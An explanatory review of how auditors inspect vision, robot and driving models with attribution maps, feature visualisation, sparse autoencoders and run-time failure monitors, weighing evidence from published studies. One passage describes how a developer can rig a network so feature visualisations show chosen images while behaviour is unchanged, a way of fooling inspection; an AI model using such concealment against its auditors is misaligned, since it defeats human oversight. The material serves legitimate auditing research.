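An auditor can only compare algorithms that someone has written down, so they also have to trust that no other algorithm fits equally well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend experiments that distinguish between competing accounts of what a component does, with predictions about which quantities should change and which should stay the same. In the collision network, swapping the speed should change the time at which the struck ball reaches the wall but not the network's estimate of the ball's mass. If the developer supplies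 the explanation, the auditor should choose the test clips after the developer has fixed both the algorithm and the map.

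## How can an explanation of a vision model look right and be wrong?

The false account of how Llama 3.1 8B carries a one was believable because it matched how people add on paper. Pictures can mislead in the same way. A heat map that covers a horse looks like an explanation to anyone who already knows that a horse classifier should use the horse. The viewer supplies much of the meaning, so the map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network.

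### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

An attribution map should show which pixels a particular trained network relied on. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers leaves it unable to recognise anything, so the map should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals.

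The simplest map, the gradient, shows how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their influence on the score. Both maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero at each step backwards through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

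Adebayo and his colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. Such a network can get over 95% of its training pictures right by memorising them, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned the digit's shape, probably because the method mostly picks out edges. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

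*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the test on newer methods, using 565 ImageNet photographs. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares each map from the trained network with the map from a randomised copy in two ways, by whether they rank the same pixels as important and by whether they contain the same local outlines. A value of 0 means that the maps are unrelated, and 1 means that they match:

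| Method | VGG-16, ranking | VGG-16, outlines | ViT-B/16, ranking | ViT-B/16, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 | −0.003 | 0.041 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.348 | 0.272 | 0.362 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε rule) | 0.341 | 0.457 | 0.165 | 0.300 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 | 0.248 | 0.861 |
| Routing game | 0.299 | 0.535 | 0.454 | 0.469 |

LIME scores groups of neighbouring pixels instead of single ones. It forms the groups from the photograph, so their borders follow the outlines in the photograph regardless of what the network computes.

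The last row shows the routing game, the paper's own method. A tuned version of it located objects in ViT-B/16 better than any competing method. But after randomisation, that version's ranking still had a similarity of 0.450 to the original, close to the figure above, while no competing method exceeded 0.272. An auditor who chose a method by how well it locates objects would therefore choose one whose maps depend relatively little on what the network learned. Part of the similarity may come from the test, because the randomised transformer kept some of its trained attention weights.

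### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the best reply to these tests. They point out that a map of pure noise would pass. One common measure of similarity between two maps *A* and *B* contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is small and the method seems to respond strongly to the weights. Gradients in these networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

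A faithful map also shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers can't use it. When Binder and his colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the lake in one photograph and the grass in another remained irrelevant. They also covered parts of pictures with blurred patches and measured how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation predicted these changes much better than the plain gradient did, although it had failed the randomisation test.

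The task also affects whether a saliency method passes a sanity check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from the ones it produced for a random network.

These are strong objections to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They are weaker as a defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps in the original experiment stayed largely the same even after the lower layers had become random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient. That seems about right, because a failure needs a good explanation and even a useless method may pass.

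### Maps that fall on the object

Researchers often judge a map by whether it highlights the object a person would point to. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92 for localisation on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Plain gradient methods dropped to 0.58–0.67 on several transformers, so a method that works on one design may not work on another.

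Such scores mean little without a random baseline. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 models with five attribution methods on three sets of pictures. Experts or annotators had marked the relevant region in each picture. If the region contained *K* pixels, the score was the share of the map's top *K* pixels that fell inside it. A random ranking would score, on average, the share of the picture that the region covers:

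| Pictures | Expected from a random ranking | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.377 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.293–0.458 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.009–0.033 |

The networks ranged from 7 million to 303 million parameters, but larger ones did not consistently score higher. Some scores were no better than chance. The best classifiers for collapsed lungs still ranked a diseased X-ray above a healthy one 87% of the time. The maps may have been wrong, or the networks may have used something outside the marked region.

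The score can't distinguish these possibilities, and it can penalise a correct map. For example, a faithful map of the horse classifier that relied on a source tag would miss the horse and score badly, although it is the map an auditor most needs to see.

### Visualisations of the wrong thing

Feature visualisation doesn't start from a photograph, so it can't copy a photograph's edges. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer could make a visualisation display almost anything.

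They added a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. An added classifier *E* outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation. With a very large constant *k*, the circuit can compute

$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1 - E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

For a photograph, *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*, so unit *A* responds to feathers. During visualisation, *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*, so the optimiser produces an image of a doughnut. The classifier told photographs from the optimiser's images with 99.49% accuracy. This is easy because the optimiser starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph. When the experimenters disguised the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

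A second trick, which needs no classifier, adds "silent units" to the network. Synthetic pictures activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the silent units were given thresholds that no photograph in the training data reached. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

Few developers would go to this trouble, as Geirhos and his colleagues acknowledge, so their finding about ordinary networks is more important. If a visualisation of "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats. They found that ordinary networks process visualisations and photographs along largely different paths, and concluded that the method does not explain how networks process natural images. They also proved that the method is guaranteed to be reliable only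 for someone who already knows a lot about the network.

This conclusion may be too strong. A synthetic picture could take an unusual path through the network and still give a useful hint about what a unit detects. Geirhos and his colleagues also consider visualisations useful for exploration. Researchers studying curve detectors used them this way, as a first step before stricter tests.

Both tricks need units that almost never fire on photographs, so an auditor who suspects a disguise could also remove such units and repeat the visualisation. If the pictures changed completely, that would be a reason to investigate, although an undisguised network could also contain detectors for very rare things.

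### Can people use the pictures?

An accurate picture is of little use if people can't predict anything from it. Psychophysical experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled images, can test whether they can. In a typical version, the participant sees examples that activate a unit strongly and examples that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new photographs will activate it more, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

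*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used psychophysical experiments to compare a range of networks. Units were no easier to interpret in larger models, in models trained on more data, or in models that performed better on their original task. Neither the architecture nor the training scheme helped.

The study tested individual units. If a network spreads a feature over many units, participants may do badly even though the feature is understandable. The forced choice can also be too easy. Suppose one person thinks a unit detects dogs' heads and another thinks it detects fur. If the two new photographs show a dog and a lorry, both people choose correctly. Photographs of a shaved dog and a fur coat would be a better test, because the two people would choose differently.

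Cammarata credits the readable neurons in his retrained InceptionV1 to a better architecture, which seems to contradict part of the 2023 result. He used a different standard for a readable neuron, so comparing the two results would require running the same forced-choice test on his networks.

Automated measures don't need human participants. *MICLIP* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic descriptions of neurons in the last layer of ImageNet classifiers, where each neuron's correct description is the name of its class. An existing method, CLIP-Dissect, named 95.6% of the neurons in ResNet-50 correctly, and the paper's own method, also called MICLIP, named all of them. The test is objective, but it covers only the layer where the answers are already known. Choosing the class that activates each neuron most was correct for 99.4% of them, so a simple method is nearly enough to pass.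 The test also doesn't show whether a person could use the descriptions to predict a mistake.

### Is a strongly active unit an important one?

Many of these methods describe a unit by the pictures that activate it most. They assume that a higher activation means that the unit's concept plays a larger part in the network's decision. Shi and his colleagues dispute this. A simple invented example shows why they could be right. Suppose that three neurons feed directly into the score for "dog":

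| Neuron | Activation | Weight into "dog" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | 4 |

The most active neuron contributes least, and the neuron with a negative activation contributes four times as much.

MICLIP learns a linear map from a layer's activations into the space in which CLIP compares pictures with words. It trains the map to match both the picture and the label that the network predicted. For each class, Shi and his colleagues then chose the five units that best matched the class name. They doubled the units' activations in one experiment and set them to zero in another, and compared the effects with those of the five most active units. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for doubling and then for removal:

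| Units changed | Five most active | Five chosen by MICLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, ResNet-50 | +2.27 / −8.98 | +5.32 / −17.24 |
| Neurons, ViT-B/16 | −0.19 / −1.43 | +0.18 / −0.04 |
| Neurons, CLIP | −8.05 / −23.30 | +1.10 / −1.50 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, ResNet-50 | +4.34 / −11.98 | +3.89 / −10.99 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, ViT-B/16 | +3.68 / −22.77 | +5.57 / −32.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, CLIP | +0.43 / −15.94 | +5.88 / −17.70 |

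MICLIP's choices usually did better, although choosing the most active features worked slightly better for ResNet-50's sparse autoencoder. In CLIP, removing the most active neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing MICLIP's, so strong activation is related to some kind of importance. But doubling the activations of the most active neurons also reduced accuracy. Perhaps the network needs these neurons for many classes, in which case they would be important without representing the class in question. Measuring the loss of accuracy on all the other classes would test this.

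### Two circuits for the same answer

An explanation can also pass an intervention test when a completely different explanation passes the same test. An invented network with four neurons is small enough to check every possible circuit. It looks at two lamps and decides whether exactly one is lit. *L* and *R* are 1 when the left and right lamps are on and 0 when they are off:

$$h_1 = \max(0, L - R), \quad h_2 = \max(0, R - L), \quad h_3 = \max(0, L + R - 1), \quad h_4 = L + R$$

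The score is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃ + *h*₄, and the answer is "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

| Lamps lit | Full network | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to choose which of the four neurons to keep and which to set to zero, and six of them give the correct answer for every picture. The two smallest of these circuits share no neurons. One compares the lamps in each direction, while the other counts the lit lamps and cancels the total if both are on. A researcher who found either circuit could remove the other neurons and report perfect accuracy.

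Removing one circuit also doesn't show which one the network uses, because the other still gives the right answers. But removing either one reduces the score for a single lit lamp from 2 to 1, which shows that the full network uses both. In a real network, nobody can check every combination of units, because a layer with 512 units has about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets. Żukowska and colleagues' search already found partly different circuits for the same class when they changed the sample of pictures.

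Hu and colleagues argue that the field needs a "logic of inference" for moving from such results to claims about mechanisms. They separate several questions that researchers often treat as one. Is the neuron, the circuit or the whole population the right thing to study? Does the network use the information it represents? What does each part do, how do the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same under other conditions? The answers also depend on how the researcher took the measurements.

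One of their examples from neuroscience is much like the lamp network. Before a mouse moves, both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, the activity there was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Comparing the two results showed that either half could maintain the plan to move and help restore the other, whereas silencing only one half would have revealed much less.

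Hu and his colleagues suggest looking for a level of description at which explanations agree. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different individual features that occupy mostly the same subspaces, and different components may carry out the same algorithm. This is a good reply when the explanations differ only in detail, but it wouldn't reconcile the two lamp circuits, because they use different algorithms.

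### Five checks and their blind spots

An auditor could turn these failures into five checks:

| Check | What the auditor does | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | Repeats the analysis on an untrained copy and compares the scores with those of random maps or units | A method that responds to the weights but misrepresents them, or one that mostly produces noise |
| Held-out prediction | Fixes the description, then predicts activations on new pictures | Failures on kinds of picture that nobody chose, and whether the network uses the unit |
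| Intervention | Changes the named parts, and random parts of the same size as a control | Backup parts, and effects through routes that the network doesn't normally use |
| Rival explanation | Finds a picture or an edit for which two accounts predict different results | A third account that nobody has proposed |
| Usefulness | Tests whether people or an automated judge predict the network's errors better with the explanation than without it | A false explanation that happens to give good predictions on the test pictures |

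The right baseline depends on the claim. An untrained copy of the model is a suitable baseline for sparse autoencoders and flexible alignment maps, but a claim about information hidden inside a video generator should be tested against the model's own estimate of the finished clip.

Interventions can succeed for the wrong reason, even though they look like the most decisive check. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes attributions that preserve a network's output but change the internal path of the computation. An unconstrained method of this kind could make ResNet-50 produce a chosen class from an entirely black picture in 97.1% of cases. The picture contained no evidence for the class, so the method must have created it. A constrained version reduced the rate to 0.1%.

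An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance. In another example from Hu and colleagues, temporarily silencing a region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupted its song, but the song recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could work without the silenced one. Setting a unit to zero may similarly disturb later layers, and an auditor can reduce this risk by replacing the unit's activation with its activation from another photograph.

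## What have audits found by looking inside vision systems?

The horse classifier that relied on a source tag is still the best-known case of a vision model using the wrong evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered this from attribution maps and confirmed the tag's effect by editing photographs.

Inspecting maps for thousands of photographs by hand is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated the search with a method called SpRAy. It computes a map for every photograph in a category, links photographs that have similar maps, and looks for groups with few links between them. The horse photographs fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the remaining two, it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other.

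SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that had not relied on the tag. This network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by eye. They confirmed the finding by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output. This test is easy to run, but a researcher would have to suspect the padding before thinking to try it. Lapuschkin and colleagues do not report repairing either classifier.

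In another of their cases, a network that played the video game Atari Pinball scored without limit by nudging the table. Its maps showed that it ignored the flippers, but anyone watching a game could have seen that it never used them.

### A searchable index of neurons

SemanticLens looks for shortcuts in the neurons themselves. Researchers at Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, and their colleagues published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2025. As Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe it, the program collects the pictures that activate a neuron most and crops each to the part that mattered. It then passes the crops through CLIP or a similar model and averages the resulting vectors:

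$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Here *E_k* is the set of crops for neuron *k* and *F* is the CLIP-like model. An auditor can then type "watermark" and get a list of the neurons whose vectors are closest to that word's vector.

For an audit, someone writes two lists, one of valid concepts for a category and one of spurious ones. The program scores each neuron against both. Its spurious score is

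$$a_k = \max_{s}\big[\cos(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)\big]$$

where ϑ_s is the vector for a spurious concept and ϑ_0 the vector for an empty description. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty description, its score for palm trees is 0.08. A separate relevance score estimates how much the neuron contributes to the category, because a palm-tree neuron is harmless if the category doesn't depend on it.

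Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the category "ox" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Some relevant neurons matched none of the labels they had prepared. These neurons' pictures showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's photographs of oxen. The researchers generated pictures that contained these spurious features but no ox. When a picture contained only one feature, the network's "ox" scores were easy to tell apart from its scores on real oxen. But the network ranked "ox" among its top five labels for more than half of the pictures that showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees.

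This was a new and unwelcome finding, and the generated pictures confirmed that the shortcut affects the output. A behavioural test could also have found it, but only if someone had thought to combine the three features, each of which has little effect alone. The network also used some spurious or background feature in each of 26 further categories, such as snow for "shovel". The researchers didn't measure how many mistakes this causes, and some use of background is probably harmless.

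The index is less useful for showing that a fault is absent. Neurons that respond to several things can match neither list, and Dreyer and colleagues found many such neurons in VGG-16. If a search for "watermark" returns nothing, the model may still represent watermarks, but not clearly in any single neuron.

### Rulers and plasters in a melanoma classifier

The medical audit provides the most complete evidence because the researchers also tried to repair the model. They examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They counted the signs dermatologists look for, such as asymmetry, ragged borders and unusual colours, as valid concepts. Spurious concepts included rulers, plasters, hairs and reddened skin. They compared neurons with these descriptions using a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin.

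The network had neurons for several valid signs, but also for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. The relevance scores were worrying because red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. The first removed the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer. The second retrained the network after removing photographs that contained the artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts into other photographs at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean test photographs, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

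They then pasted rulers and plasters from other test photographs into the clean ones, or gave the skin a red tint. The network without the 40 neurons was still very sensitive to these changes. Adding red, for example, cut its accuracy on harmless conditions by more than 20 percentage points. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive.

The failure of the first repair matters for auditing because a mechanistic diagnosis seems to make it possible to fix a network by removing the offending parts. The network had probably spread the information over neurons nobody had labelled. An auditor who checked only accuracy on clean photographs would have seen a small improvement and might have accepted the repair.

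The retrained network passed its test on photographs it had not seen, but they came from the same collection, and the researchers had added the artefacts themselves. Photographs from another hospital would be a better test. The shortcuts were already known, because the list of spurious features came from earlier studies. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* gives other examples, including medical models influenced by hospital identifiers and scanner properties. An auditor with such a list can paste a ruler into a few hundred photographs and measure the effect without examining the network's internals. The internal search helped more with the repair than with finding the shortcuts, because the pictures that activated the ruler neurons led the researchers to the training photographs they needed to remove.

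### Aircraft features that change nothing

Suppressing a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found may not change the output. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a network that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma picked eight readable features from a dictionary of 8,192, including ones for the struts of biplanes and the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and ran two kinds of test:

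| Change | Average drop in the correct family's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere in the picture | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

Sharma concludes that the features mark important regions but are not decisive on their own, because the network draws evidence from many features. This is plausible, but the blurring test has a weak control. A random region may contain sky or runway, and blurring almost any part of the aircraft would probably do more damage. Blurring another part of the same aircraft would be a better control.

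The study found no faults and didn't attempt any repairs, but it does show why auditors need to interpret null results carefully. If an auditor suppressed a feature for an airline's logo and saw no effect, the network might still be using the logo through other features. Painting over the logo in the photograph would be an easier and more reliable test.

### Robots that replay a recorded position

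There seems to be no published audit in which an outsider used a model's internal representation of position, speed or another physical variable to find a fault in a deployed driving, robotic or video system. In the closest work, researchers studied models they had trained or downloaded.

Several of these studies concern vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) asked whether the activations represent the object or only its former location. They recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them into the same model at every step of another task, in a different scene. The robot should have gone to the bowl's new location if the activations encoded "pick up the bowl", or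 followed the old path if they encoded coordinates.

The model π0.5 followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The effect was weaker in some other models, at 52.1% in SmolVLA and 57.0% in GR00T N1.5. On a real arm, π0.5 performed the recorded task instead of the requested one in all 26 trials with one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 when the tasks were swapped. It almost never did so without the recorded activations or with random ones. When the experimenters moved the object 10 to 15 cm after recording, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials.

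Grant and colleagues take this result as the mechanism behind the failures, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the numbers. They replaced activations in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component, just before it outputs the movement. By then, even a model that used its camera perfectly would have worked out where to move, so replaying those activations would replay the movement. When they didn't insert the recorded activations, the real arm did go to the object's new position. The experiment shows that the late layers hold coordinates, but not that the model ignores the camera when it computes them.

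Behavioural tests had already found the underlying fault with less work. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which slightly moving the objects cut the success rate to zero for two models and to at most 38% for π0.5. In one of their own behavioural tests, they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, and it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Probes on the late layers of each model that takes instructions could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so an auditor who relied on probes might have concluded that π0.5 understood the instruction. The study doesn't offer a fix.

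### An alarm built from internal states

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used internal states to detect failures while a robot was working. Its system, MIND, gives each sparse autoencoder feature a name from a fixed list, such as "gripper near bowl", "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature gets a name only if the description is true at least 90% of the time it fires, and the researchers count the name only if this also holds on new attempts. The names describe coarse physical variables, closer to yes-or-no conditions than to measurements.

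A simple linear model then scores the named features and raises an alarm when they depart from the pattern of successful attempts. Because the model is linear, its score is exactly the sum of each feature's contribution. For example, if "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, the alarm can indicate that the robot is about to close its gripper too early.

To check whether the features affect movement, the researchers fixed single features at high values while a simulated robot ran. In the model OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Fixing the feature named for movement in the positive *x* direction cut the share of steps with that movement from 36% to 6%. The feature predicted the movement correctly, but an auditor who used it to correct the robot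 would have made the robot's error worse.

The alarm worked well in simulation and much less well on a real arm. The table gives the probability that it ranked a failed attempt above a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5:

| π0.5 | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Real arm, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Real arm, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

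On the real arm, the uncertainty was too large to tell whether any of these four scores is better than guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the operator, who cut off failing attempts after about two seconds and so left little failure to detect. A variant they had chosen in advance did better on the stove task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, and raised one false alarm.

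The researchers also compared MIND with a rule that raises an alarm when an attempt takes longer than 95% of successful ones. That rule reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for MIND, so the internal features do more than measure time. A fairer comparison would be with a monitor that observes the robot from outside, without access to the model, but the main experiments don't include one. On the real arm, such a monitor could use the joint-sensor readings and the outlines of objects in camera images, which the researchers used to label the concepts automatically.

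An outside monitor couldn't show whether the model had misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. MIND, which diagnoses failures but doesn't repair them, is meant to make that distinction. So far, its written diagnosis has given the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a mechanical rule applied to the same record.

### Driving models

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, the models' plans improved when the researchers corrected their internal predictions. However, these models don't use cameras. They receive the positions of other vehicles and a map as numbers. The researchers also read the improved plans from the activations with a probe, so the result doesn't show that a car would have avoided a crash. A purely behavioural test in the same study found a different fault. When the researchers removed other vehicles at random,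 which should make driving easier, the models drove worse. This suggests that they depended on irrelevant traffic.

*Driving the Wrong Way* studies models that use cameras, and it comes closest to repairing one. Its two authors, one of whom works at the car-parts company AUMOVIO, trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer just before the model scores its possible paths. They report that suppressing features associated with errors improved collision avoidance and compliance with traffic lights without retraining. They also check whether the autoencoder's features represent the car's speed and acceleration, but the model receives both as inputs, so finding them would not be surprising. An auditor would learn much more from finding a pedestrian's speed, which the model has to work out from the images.

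### What access does an auditor need?

These cases needed very different levels of access:

| Access | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Editing the input and comparing scores | Pasting a ruler into a photograph, moving a bowl |
| Reading activations | Probes, sparse autoencoders, run-time alarms | Naming the states of a robot's gripper |
| Changing activations | Testing whether a named part affects the output | Forcing a motion feature to a high value |
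| Weights | Relevance scores, untrained copies for comparison, repairs | Removing 40 neurons from the melanoma classifier |
| Training data | Tracing a shortcut to its source and retraining without it | Removing photographs that contain plasters |

An auditor who knows what to look for can confirm most of the faults above from the system's outputs alone, as long as those include scores as well as labels. Looking inside the network mainly helps the auditor decide what to test. The melanoma case suggests that fixing a fault also requires the training data, since editing the network alone didn't work.

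An auditor with read-only access to activations can't run a counterfactual test on them. The auditor also needs to know that the activations come from the deployed model. If the developer supplies them as a file, the auditor could rerun a few inputs on the deployed system and check that the outputs match.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Dreyer and colleagues mention the European Union's AI Act as one reason developers need to understand a model's components. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires extensive documentation, including the system's general logic, main design choices, training data and test results. Developers must also keep automatic logs, provide for human oversight, and make the system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, how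 it can provide information that helps explain its output.

None of this requires a mechanistic account. A developer can describe a network's general logic by giving its architecture and training objective, without knowing what any neuron does. An attribution map might count as information that helps explain an output, even if it would fail the randomisation tests. The Act also requires accuracy and robustness, which developers can demonstrate with behavioural tests.

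The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cars are largely outside these rules because the Act leaves their requirements to the law on vehicle approval.

For most of the listed uses, developers assess their own systems. An outside body that does the assessment can examine the training and test data. It can also request the trained model and its parameters, but only if it needs them to assess compliance and has exhausted all other reasonable means. For example, before searching a melanoma classifier for neurons that respond to rulers, it would have to show that testing the classifier on photographs with rulers pasted in was not enough.
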